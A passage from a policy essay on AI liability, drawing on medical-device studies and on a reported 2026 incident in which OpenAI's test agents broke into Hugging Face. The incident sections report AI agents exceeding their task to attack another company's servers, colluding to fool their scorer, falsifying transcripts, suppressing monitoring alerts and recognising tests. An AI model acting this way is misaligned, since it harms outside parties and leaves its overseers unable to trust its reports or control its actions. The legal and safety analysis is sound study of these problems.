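
Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, economists at Toronto and Harvard, have since studied medical devices in three settings. The first was a change in the liability of doctors, who use the devices but do not make them. Their *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016, published in a journal in 2017) examined American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005.

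In their model, a doctor values a technology at its expected benefit to the patient, minus the probability of a malpractice claim times what a claim would cost the doctor. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical devices, with benefits and costs on the same arbitrary scale.

| Device | Benefit | Risk of a claim | Value if a claim costs 1 | Value if a claim costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
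| Standard | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Safer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Riskier but more effective | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The more expensive claims are, the more doctors favor safer devices over more effective ones. A cap on damages therefore shrinks inventors' market for safer devices and expands their market for more effective ones, but theory alone does not determine which change is larger.

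In the data, the lost market had the larger effect. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower where a cap on damages was in force, and most of the drop came after five years. The drop was largest in fields where doctors face many claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and too small to distinguish from zero in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general decline in inventiveness in those states is a less likely explanation. Much of the drop came from inventors who were practising doctors living in the states with caps.

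This suggests that holding a hospital liable for wrong doses would create demand for programs that catch them. A supplier of AI safety components could gain from strict liability on its customers and lose from a cap on that liability. But the finding does not show that patients were better off. Patent counts measure inventions rather than benefits to patients, and some of the missing inventions might have protected doctors from lawsuits more than they helped patients. Caps also had no measurable effect on the patents that other inventors cited most or least.

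On the other side, Viscusi cites work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who associated caps and other liability reforms with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor accidents, between 1981 and 2000. The two results are compatible, because a state can have fewer new patents and still have fewer deaths from existing products and services. But they make it hard to say that more liability is simply good or bad for safety.

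### When suppliers walk away

The clearest case of liability suppressing innovation involves medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. In response, large suppliers stopped supplying materials for implants of every kind, including products unrelated to the lawsuits.

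Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019; journal version 2022) compared American patent applications for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell 36% relative to the other devices. The gap widened as more suppliers left. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign polymers. That comparison helps rule out a worldwide loss of patient interest in implants as the cause.

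DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its market. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the harm from injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

They expect the same thing to happen wherever a large supplier sells a general-purpose input to small firms that could go bankrupt, particularly when the harm is hard to predict. They name AI as a natural candidate. Suppose a dosing firm pays a large developer 10 cents per dose to use its language model. A million doses bring the developer $100,000 and injure 10 patients, whose losses total $2 million. If the developer expects to pay even a tenth of those losses, or $200,000, it loses money on this customer. It could charge more if it could estimate the risk. If it can't, it could refuse all medical customers at almost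 no cost to itself, and the dosing firm may then have to close.

This mechanism does not require an AI-specific rule. The EU's software-neutral directive could also trigger it, because the model developer, as a component maker, would have to defend such claims even when the dosing firm was at fault.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they had taken no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting gradually recovered after four or five years, though Galasso and Luo treat this part of their analysis as illustrative. It did not later surge to make up for the earlier decline, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

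An equivalent exemption would protect a model developer that played no part in designing the dosing product. It would reduce safety more than the 1998 exemption did, because the developer of a hosted model can correct the model's behaviour for every customer, while a polymer supplier cannot change an implant already in a patient's jaw. It would also leave an injured patient without compensation if the dosing firm went bankrupt. Vitek's patients sued DuPont because Vitek had gone bankrupt. An exemption for suppliers therefore makes most sense together with compulsory insurance for the firms they supply.

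### While the lawsuits last

The implant study is about how fear of liability spreads through a supply chain. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), since published in a journal, examines firms that were themselves sued over devices they had sold. It covers 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation involving more than 215,000 individual cases.

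During the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to launch a new product in the same narrow category. The drop was about half as large for other firms in that category. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and they did not slow in other categories. The firms kept patenting and shifted towards patents on safety. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reported problems with devices they introduced during and after the litigation. This suggests that the newer devices were safer, but it is not conclusive, because Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device.

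Some of the slowdown may have come from legal advice. Lawyers recommend caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit because a better design can help the plaintiff argue that the old one was defective. A developer facing claims over tenfold overdoses might hesitate to add a dose ceiling for the same reason. But under European law, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update.

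The same study shows that the amount of litigation depends on more than the liability rule. For 20 years, American regulators let some manufacturers report device problems in a database that the public could not see. Public reports were linked to lawsuits, but additional reports in the hidden database were not. Requiring AI developers to publish incidents could therefore increase their liability costs even if the law on negligence and defects stayed the same.

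A lawsuit over a language model's design could affect several kinds of product at once, because the same model may underlie a dosing program, a tutoring service and a bank's help desk. Medical devices such as hip implants, by contrast, have their own product categories. If AI followed the same pattern, litigation over one dosing program would slow the launch of other dosing programs but not the rest of the industry.

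### Europe's forecast for an AI rule

The European Commission tried to predict the effect of an AI-specific rule when it proposed the AI Liability Directive. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) relies partly on a 2020 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, in which European companies named liability for possible damage more often than any other obstacle to adopting AI. The survey is useful evidence that companies worry about liability, but it does not show what would reassure them. One company may want lower damages, another clearer law and a third affordable insurance. Ipsos also conducted the survey before generative AI had reached most offices.

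To put a monetary value on this concern, the Commission's consultants estimated what share of each sector's AI products legal uncertainty and differences between national laws might affect. Their estimates ranged from about 20% in property and in oil and gas to about 40% in health and transport. Multiplying these shares by the size of the AI market gave a total of €1.7 billion to €5.0 billion for 2021. Almost all of this range comes from using two different market sizes, €5.4 billion and €15.5 billion, rather than from uncertainty about the effect of liability rules. The consultants held the affected share constant, at 32% of the market overall.

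The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) predicted that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the European AI market in 2025 and raise annual liability premiums by €5 million to €16 million. These figures should not be compared as benefit and cost, because extra sales are not the same as profit or welfare. A separate calculation put the welfare gain at €30 million to €54 million for robot vacuum cleaners alone, a product that rarely causes serious injury. The Commission acknowledged that it lacked the data to quantify the effects properly, since most of the products were not yet on sale.

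Part of the predicted gain came from consumer confidence. In research for the Commission, people who thought they were less likely to receive compensation for harm caused by AI were also less willing to use it. The Commission inferred that easier claims would increase adoption. This is plausible for a household robot that people choose for themselves. It is less plausible for the dosing program, because the hospital chooses it and the patient may never know it exists. Even for household products, the evidence is a correlation between what people believe and what they say they would buy. In the Commission's public consultation, 77 of 95 citizens expected liability rules to damage trust in AI if they were not adapted to it, while 49 of 85 business respondents disagreed.

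The Commission also assumed that without a European rule, member states would write their own AI liability laws. Its forecast therefore compares one European AI rule with legal uncertainty and differing national rules, not with a technology-neutral rule. The Commission rejected strict liability for every use of AI partly because it predicted that such a rule would discourage investment. It withdrew the directive in 2025, so nobody can check the forecast against what happened.

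None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI-specific liability rule on investment, releases or adoption. California's AB 316 probably changes too little to have a measurable effect. Comparing Californian developers with those in other states would not help much, because out-of-state developers face the same rule when sued in California. A more promising test would be whether developers withhold products from a state after it changes its law, and whether they withhold AI products more than other software that does the same job.

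### Open models and customers' businesses

As support for strict liability grew in October 2026, Kahn (2026) warned in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously* that the rule could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Both warnings are reasonable, but they depend on who has to pay.

Anybody can download, run and modify an open model. Its developer usually earns nothing from each copy, so the developer cannot add expected damages to a price, and cannot withdraw a faulty copy from someone else's computer. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can charge users enough to cover expected damages and can withdraw a faulty version. Strict liability for everything users do would therefore burden the open model's developer much more, even if the rule's wording were neutral.

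One reply is that if a firm retrains an open model for drug dosing and sells the result, the law could hold that firm liable instead of the original developer. The EU's Product Liability Directive already exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity. That exemption protects a university or a hobbyist, but perhaps not a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services.

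Another reply is that discouraging some open releases may be the right result. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects powerful open models to cause a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". Altman's company competes with those models, so his warning deserves somewhat less weight, but if it is correct, a rule that stopped the most dangerous releases would be working as intended. However, Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits that developers cannot charge for applies most strongly to open models, which are usually free. A rule limited to the most dangerous capabilities would prevent fewer of those benefits than strict liability for all AI.

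The prediction that developers will take over their customers' businesses is weaker. Suppose that, per dose, a developer earns 10 cents for supplying the model and is liable for $2 of expected harm. It could start its own dosing service and collect the full price of a dose, or it could raise its charge to $2.10 and let the dosing firm pass the cost on to hospitals. Taking over makes sense mainly if the developer could run the service more safely, or if it cannot tell careful customers from careless ones and the careless ones are too poor to reimburse it. In the first case, patients may gain even if competition suffers.

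The implant suppliers left the market rather than take over their customers' work. Such withdrawal may be the greater danger in small markets such as drug dosing, while a takeover is more likely in a market large enough to be worth entering. Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to compete with their customers, so if one opened a dosing service, that would not prove that liability was the cause. A rule that made the deployer pay would instead give developers a reason to keep selling models and leave the hospital's work to somebody else.

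### One rule for everyone

Companies often argue that a uniform rule would reduce legal costs. This argument is strongest for rules that are uniform across countries. A developer selling in several European countries has to find out how each one treats proof and fault, and small firms rarely have lawyers who can do that. Injured people face higher costs too. Legal experts consulted for the Commission estimated that lawyers' fees in Austria would be at least €6,500 higher in a case involving AI, and as much as €58,000 higher in the most expensive cases. A patient with a €10,000 loss would be unlikely to sue.

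The AI Liability Directive would not have guaranteed uniform rules across the EU, because member states could have kept or adopted rules more favourable to victims. The Commission conceded that this would not create a completely level playing field. Kullas and Harta, in *AI Liability*, a policy brief on the proposal, doubted that harmonising the rules on evidence and proof would help the internal market at all, arguing that such rules do not affect whether a company can market an AI product. That goes a little far, since a company that can't estimate its liability may decide not to enter a country, but it is a fair objection to the Commission's confident prediction of 5–7% more cross-border trade in the affected products.

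One liability rule for all software avoids disputes over what counts as AI, but it does not by itself prevent arguments over what a careful developer would have done. For an opaque model, that argument is likely to be the expensive part, so a uniform presumption of defect would save the patient more in legal costs than a uniform duty of care.

### Immunity and the speed of deployment

Some good evidence for immunity comes from medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that devices that had passed the federal regulator's strictest review were exempt from most state-law claims about the features the regulator had reviewed. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices then fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices that had passed a lighter review. Lawsuits over the exempt devices were also no longer associated with fewer new products, perhaps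 because the remaining claims were more about faulty manufacturing than design.

So immunity can probably speed up releases that litigation was delaying. But the manufacturers in *Riegel* first had to give a regulator scientific evidence, including clinical studies, that their devices were safe and effective. The RISE Act would protect AI developers that publish documents about their models, without a regulator deciding whether the models are safe enough to sell. The device study therefore gives little reason to expect equally safe products under the Act.

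Faster release does not guarantee faster adoption. If the developer is immune, the hospital or the patient bears the loss from a wrong dose. A hospital that cannot recover anything from a careless developer may test the program for longer, insist on a pharmacist's approval or decide not to buy it. The study of damage caps suggests a further risk for developers, because limiting the hospital's liability as well would remove part of its reason to pay for a safer program.

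## Highly capable autonomous agents

In the dosing case, a program produced one wrong figure and somebody acted on it. An AI agent, by contrast, receives a goal and works out the steps itself, sometimes over several days and with access to other people's computers. Its developer may never have chosen the harmful act or had any dealings with the victim. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a good test of both kinds of liability rule because investigators have documented it in unusual detail.

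### What the agents did

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

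Nobody told the models to carry out the attack. OpenAI told them to hack but not to "leave the building", as KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, put it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 of free model use. OpenAI defined the scope and could remove confidential material. The investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

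Under most liability rules, the conduct of OpenAI's staff matters more than the agents' conduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with reduced safeguards. In late May, a team inside the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. The company made repairs and resumed testing. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

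### Negligence and purely financial loss

Negligence is the obvious claim for Hugging Face, because it depends on what OpenAI's people did, not on what the agents intended. The warning in May would be important evidence, since the law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn in their work. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted an attack through unknown flaws. But courts normally ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and hacking is a foreseeable result of testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards.

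A bigger obstacle is that negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss between strangers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused compensation to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. If Hugging Face's only losses were staff time and the cost of securing its systems, OpenAI would rely on the same rule. Hugging Face could reply that the agents interfered with its servers, which are property, but it is unclear whether an intrusion that breaks nothing counts as damage.

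Suppose instead that the agents had altered a dosing program stored on the platform, and that a hospital downloaded it and gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient's $200,000 loss would come from a physical injury, so the rule on financial loss would not apply. The patient would have to prove a longer chain of events, but might still have a better claim than the company whose servers the agents entered.

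### Harm before supply

Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face. In the United States it applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype "not intended for release". For the same reason, a pedestrian hit by a carmaker's prototype during a road test has to sue for negligence.

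The EU directive's exception for products that were never placed on the market or put into service may not protect a developer that uses an unreleased agent to run its own business in the EU, because putting into service includes a product's first use there in the course of a commercial activity. A safety test fits that definition less easily. In any case, the directive would not cover Hugging Face's financial losses or business data.

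A model that is already on sale raises a similar problem. OpenAI tested its models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, so a developer could argue that the version that caused the damage was a different product, which nobody had received. This gap is serious because an agent may be most dangerous during testing. A rule that based liability on running software rather than supplying it would close the gap without defining AI. Germany's rule for vehicle keepers works this way, so a prototype's keeper is also liable during a road test.

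### Seven hundred employees

Suppose OpenAI had hired 700 people to take the test, and they had broken into Hugging Face to find out how they would be marked. California holds employers liable for wrongs that are a foreseeable outgrowth of the job, including wrongs the employer had forbidden, so Hugging Face would have a good claim against OpenAI. OpenAI might argue that the employees were acting for themselves, but breaking into another system to cheat on a hacking test is close to the work it gave them.

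Hugging Face loses its vicarious liability claim when agents do the work, because an agent, like the dosing model, cannot commit the legal wrong that such a claim requires. OpenAI could still be vicariously liable for its human staff if, for example, someone saw the warning signs in May and carelessly failed to pass them on. Hugging Face would then have to prove ordinary negligence again.

### Computer crime without a criminal

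Intent is the same obstacle in a civil case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as in a criminal one. A victim can sue, usually if the losses reach $5,000, but must prove that the defendant violated the statute with the required state of mind. The Act also expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design, so a victim cannot use it to sue OpenAI for building its agents carelessly.

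California's computer-crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this law on 29 September 2026. LASST seeks an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

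LASST has to show that it was harmed itself, and says that its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided the work was separate from the lawsuit. It may be harder for LASST to prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST relies on AB 316, which bars OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But OpenAI does not need that argument if it can say that nobody at the company knew about the break-in at the time.

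LASST claims that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warning in May partly supports this. It shows that someone at OpenAI knew agents were getting onto the internet, but not that anyone knew they would enter Hugging Face's servers in July. A court could treat what OpenAI knew as awareness of a risk, which normally counts as recklessness rather than knowledge.

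California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, largely avoided this problem when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges unfair business practices, deception about safety and a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state does not have to prove that OpenAI knew about this particular break-in to show that the company misled people about its safeguards.

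California wants the court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also seeking the return of money people lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. But California courts can count violations by the number of people who received a deceptive statement, which could make the total far larger.

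OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published reports and strengthened its safeguards. According to the latest reports, no court had ruled on LASST's suit as of 3 October or on California's as of 16 November. Neither suit asks for damages for Hugging Face.

These facts support much of Gabriel Weil's warning, which Stanciuc reported, that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable. A careless developer is liable in negligence if its agent injures someone. But if the loss is purely financial, or the developer took reasonable care, the victim may well receive nothing.

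### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold AI agents to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or treat them as intending the foreseeable consequences of what they do. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the agents would be responsible for meeting those standards. On this view, replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty.

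In the Hugging Face case, a court would ask what it would conclude if people had done what the agents did. The agents entered private systems without permission, and a person who did that would have done so intentionally. The court would attribute the intrusion to OpenAI, and Hugging Face would have roughly the same claim against OpenAI as it would have had against the employer of 700 human intruders. The test would work for an unreleased prototype because it does not depend on whether the system has been supplied to anyone.

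Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) caution in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's explanation of its reasoning need not be true. This fiction may therefore still be needed, even though some of the agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. An objective standard lets a court decide the case from what the agents did, without deciding whether they intended it.

Ayres and Balkin's approach is more neutral in its effects than in its method. A company would be liable even if its agent lacked the required intent, whereas a person who lacked it would normally escape liability. They justify this difference on the grounds that rules about intent often protect human freedom, which a program does not need. This is convincing when the company only has to pay damages, but much less so when an executive could go to prison, because the executive is a human whose freedom those rules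 protect.

Some AI-specific proposals would have similar effects. Rhode Island's bill S0358 would presume that an AI had whatever state of mind a tort requires, which is close to Ayres and Balkin's idea. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law, and the CLAIM draft would make developers liable even if they had been careful. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley summed up the principle he wanted as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). That describes strict liability, yet the bill he wrote with Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable only if they lacked reasonable safeguards.

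The strict liability rule Paul Ohm proposed at the same hearing would cover injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in would fall outside that rule unless a court considered the platform critical infrastructure. Ohm also told Liu that existing law may apply to the incident, but relying on it will produce "a lot of confusing case law". A statute would help mainly by reducing that confusion, because each existing route to liability depends on an unsettled point.

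Maarten Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) for refining existing tort law instead of replacing it. An agent's unpredictability does not by itself defeat a negligence claim. People are unpredictable too, and courts have long decided when one person should guard against what another might do. A parent who leaves a loaded gun near a child can be negligent even though the parent cannot predict the shot. The comparison fits OpenAI's test well because the company knew what skill it was testing.

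Refining existing rules would only partly close two of the three gaps. Courts can extend foreseeability case by case, but they cannot easily remove the knowledge requirement from a criminal statute, and a careful developer would still owe nothing. Ayres and Balkin's approach goes further by holding the company responsible for what its agent did. A legislature could adopt it for harm done through any automated system, which would avoid most disputes about whether a program was an AI agent.

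### Care that no expert can check

Suppose a dosing agent outperforms every pharmacist, partly by giving unusual doses that a careful pharmacist would reject. These doses save 50 patients for every one they injure. If an injured patient sues under Abbott's test, an expert will testify that no careful pharmacist would have given that dose, and the developer will owe $200,000. The test would penalise the developer for the decisions that make the agent better than people. But if the court excused every unusual dose by an agent with a good record, it would also excuse the agent's mistakes.

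Judging whether the hospital supervised the agent properly is not much easier. A pharmacist's approval adds little if the pharmacist cannot tell an unusually good dose from a dangerous one, and Reed and colleagues warn that people in this position may rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions. They distinguish between choosing a goal, which the human user still does, and choosing how to reach it, which the user delegates to the agent. A court can still ask whether it was careful to give an agent that much freedom.

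Developers cannot rely on a test result as proof of care in the way a kettle maker can. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Suppose a test normally exposes 90% of dangerous behaviours. If a model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes only 45%. A developer that ran only the usual test might have been careful in 2023, but would find that harder to argue now.

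The records may also be less trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. According to Boone, California's complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. If a patient's case depends on an agent's log, someone has to show that the agent did not falsify it.

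A negligence claim can avoid most of this by concentrating on containment. A judge can ask which systems an agent could reach, how quickly somebody could stop it, and whether a warning reached the people in charge, all without understanding the agent's strategy. Courts are used to such questions about factories and hospitals. On the known facts, they are also the main questions about OpenAI's conduct, so the Hugging Face case is a more ordinary negligence claim than the agents' behaviour suggests.

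### Harm from many agents

The 700 agents carried out the attack together, and it may be impossible to tell which of them its success depended on. If 600 would have been enough, no single agent was necessary. This is not a problem for Hugging Face, because one company developed and ran all the agents.

Liability would be harder to assign if the agents belonged to different companies. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If a similar exchange between a hospital's dosing agent and a drug supplier's ordering agent led to a wrong dose, the hospital would blame the supplier for the message, and the supplier would blame the hospital for using an agent that followed outsiders' instructions.

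Tort law can sometimes help a victim who cannot prove which of several parties caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot had injured him. California's highest court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. The same approach would help a patient injured by one of two badly supervised agents. It would not help if every company was careful and the harm came only from the way their agents interacted, because *Summers* requires each defendant to have been negligent.

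Reed and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, the user knows the task but not the weaknesses, and some risks appear only when the parts are combined. They would leave primary responsibility with the regulated user while also holding others to account for what they contribute, know and can prevent. That division makes sense for regulation, which is their subject, but an injured patient is better off suing one defendant for the full damages and letting the companies divide them among themselves, as the EU directive allows for defective components.

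### Losses no developer could pay

An agent that can break into one company can probably break into many, and a widespread attack could cost more than any developer owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion chooses the weakest of three safety levels because it can never lose more than $5 billion of a $200 billion catastrophe. Weil proposes to strengthen deterrence before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts usually reserve these damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them even without malice or recklessness, if the accident came from the same kind of danger that could cause a loss too large to compensate.

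If the developer's model will also cause ten smaller accidents, and the developer can afford to pay for all of them, the punitive award in each would be a tenth of the expected catastrophic loss that nobody could collect.

| Safety measures | Developer's cost without punitive damages | Expected loss nobody could collect | Punitive damages per smaller accident | Developer's cost with punitive damages |
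|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $60 million | $1.95 billion | $195 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $75 million | $975 million | $97.5 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $195 million | $19.5 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive measures are now cheapest for the developer as well as for everyone else. However, a court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. If its estimate were ten times too low, the awards would be ten times too small.

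American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be valid, and in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. An award of $19.5 million to a patient who lost $200,000 is almost 100 times the compensation. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but these limits would still apply because they come from the Constitution.

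The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, a modest loss that revealed a much larger danger. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But a court can add punitive damages only if someone sues for damages, and Hugging Face had not done so by early October. The prospect of a large award might persuade a victim to sue, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to settle small cases quietly.

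Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. In Ramakrishnan's example, $20 billion of cover would increase the amount victims could collect from $5 billion to $25 billion. That would still leave $175 billion uncovered, so insurance cannot replace the punitive damages. An insurer might do more good by inspecting the developer's safeguards and refusing cover until they improved. If no insurer would sell the required policy, the requirement would work as a ban.

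### When it pays not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find. If a developer studies whether its agents can escape and finds that they can, it creates documents showing that it knew of the risk. Victims can use those documents to prove the harm was foreseeable or to seek punitive damages.

The lawsuits against OpenAI show how this can happen. The company published its own account of the break-in on 26 August and gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. LASST then took much of its complaint from that account and the investigators' report. California also cites OpenAI's later disclosures in its complaint, but alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. That is an opponent's description, and a company has many reasons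 to resist a subpoena. Still, other developers can see that OpenAI's disclosures supplied evidence against it.

Wijk and colleagues felt similar pressure. They acknowledge that they knew their report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that such concerns affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

One reply to Ramakrishnan is that ignorance is a poor defence in negligence, because negligence covers what a developer should have known as well as what it knew. This reply depends on a court being able to tell what a proper investigation would have found, which it often can't do for a new kind of agent.

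Strict liability gives developers a more reliable incentive than negligence to look for flaws. Suppose a $1 million investigation has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that is cheap to fix but would otherwise cause $50 million in harm. A strictly liable developer expects the investigation to save it $5 million in damages, for a net gain of $4 million. Under negligence, a developer that expects a court to excuse it for not investigating is $1 million better off if it doesn't. Strict liability still leaves some reason not to investigate, because internal documents can help victims prove what caused their injuries, and a developer that would go bankrupt anyway has less to gain from finding the flaw.

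Lawmakers can also protect investigations by limiting what plaintiffs can use as evidence. California bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so they could not use OpenAI's new safeguards to prove that the company had been careless with the old ones. Federal law likewise keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, although the parties can still prove the underlying facts. A similar rule for independent reports on AI incidents would have made LASST's complaint harder to write if it had also applied to suits for injunctions. Such a rule would work best alongside a duty to report incidents, because developers could otherwise say nothing.
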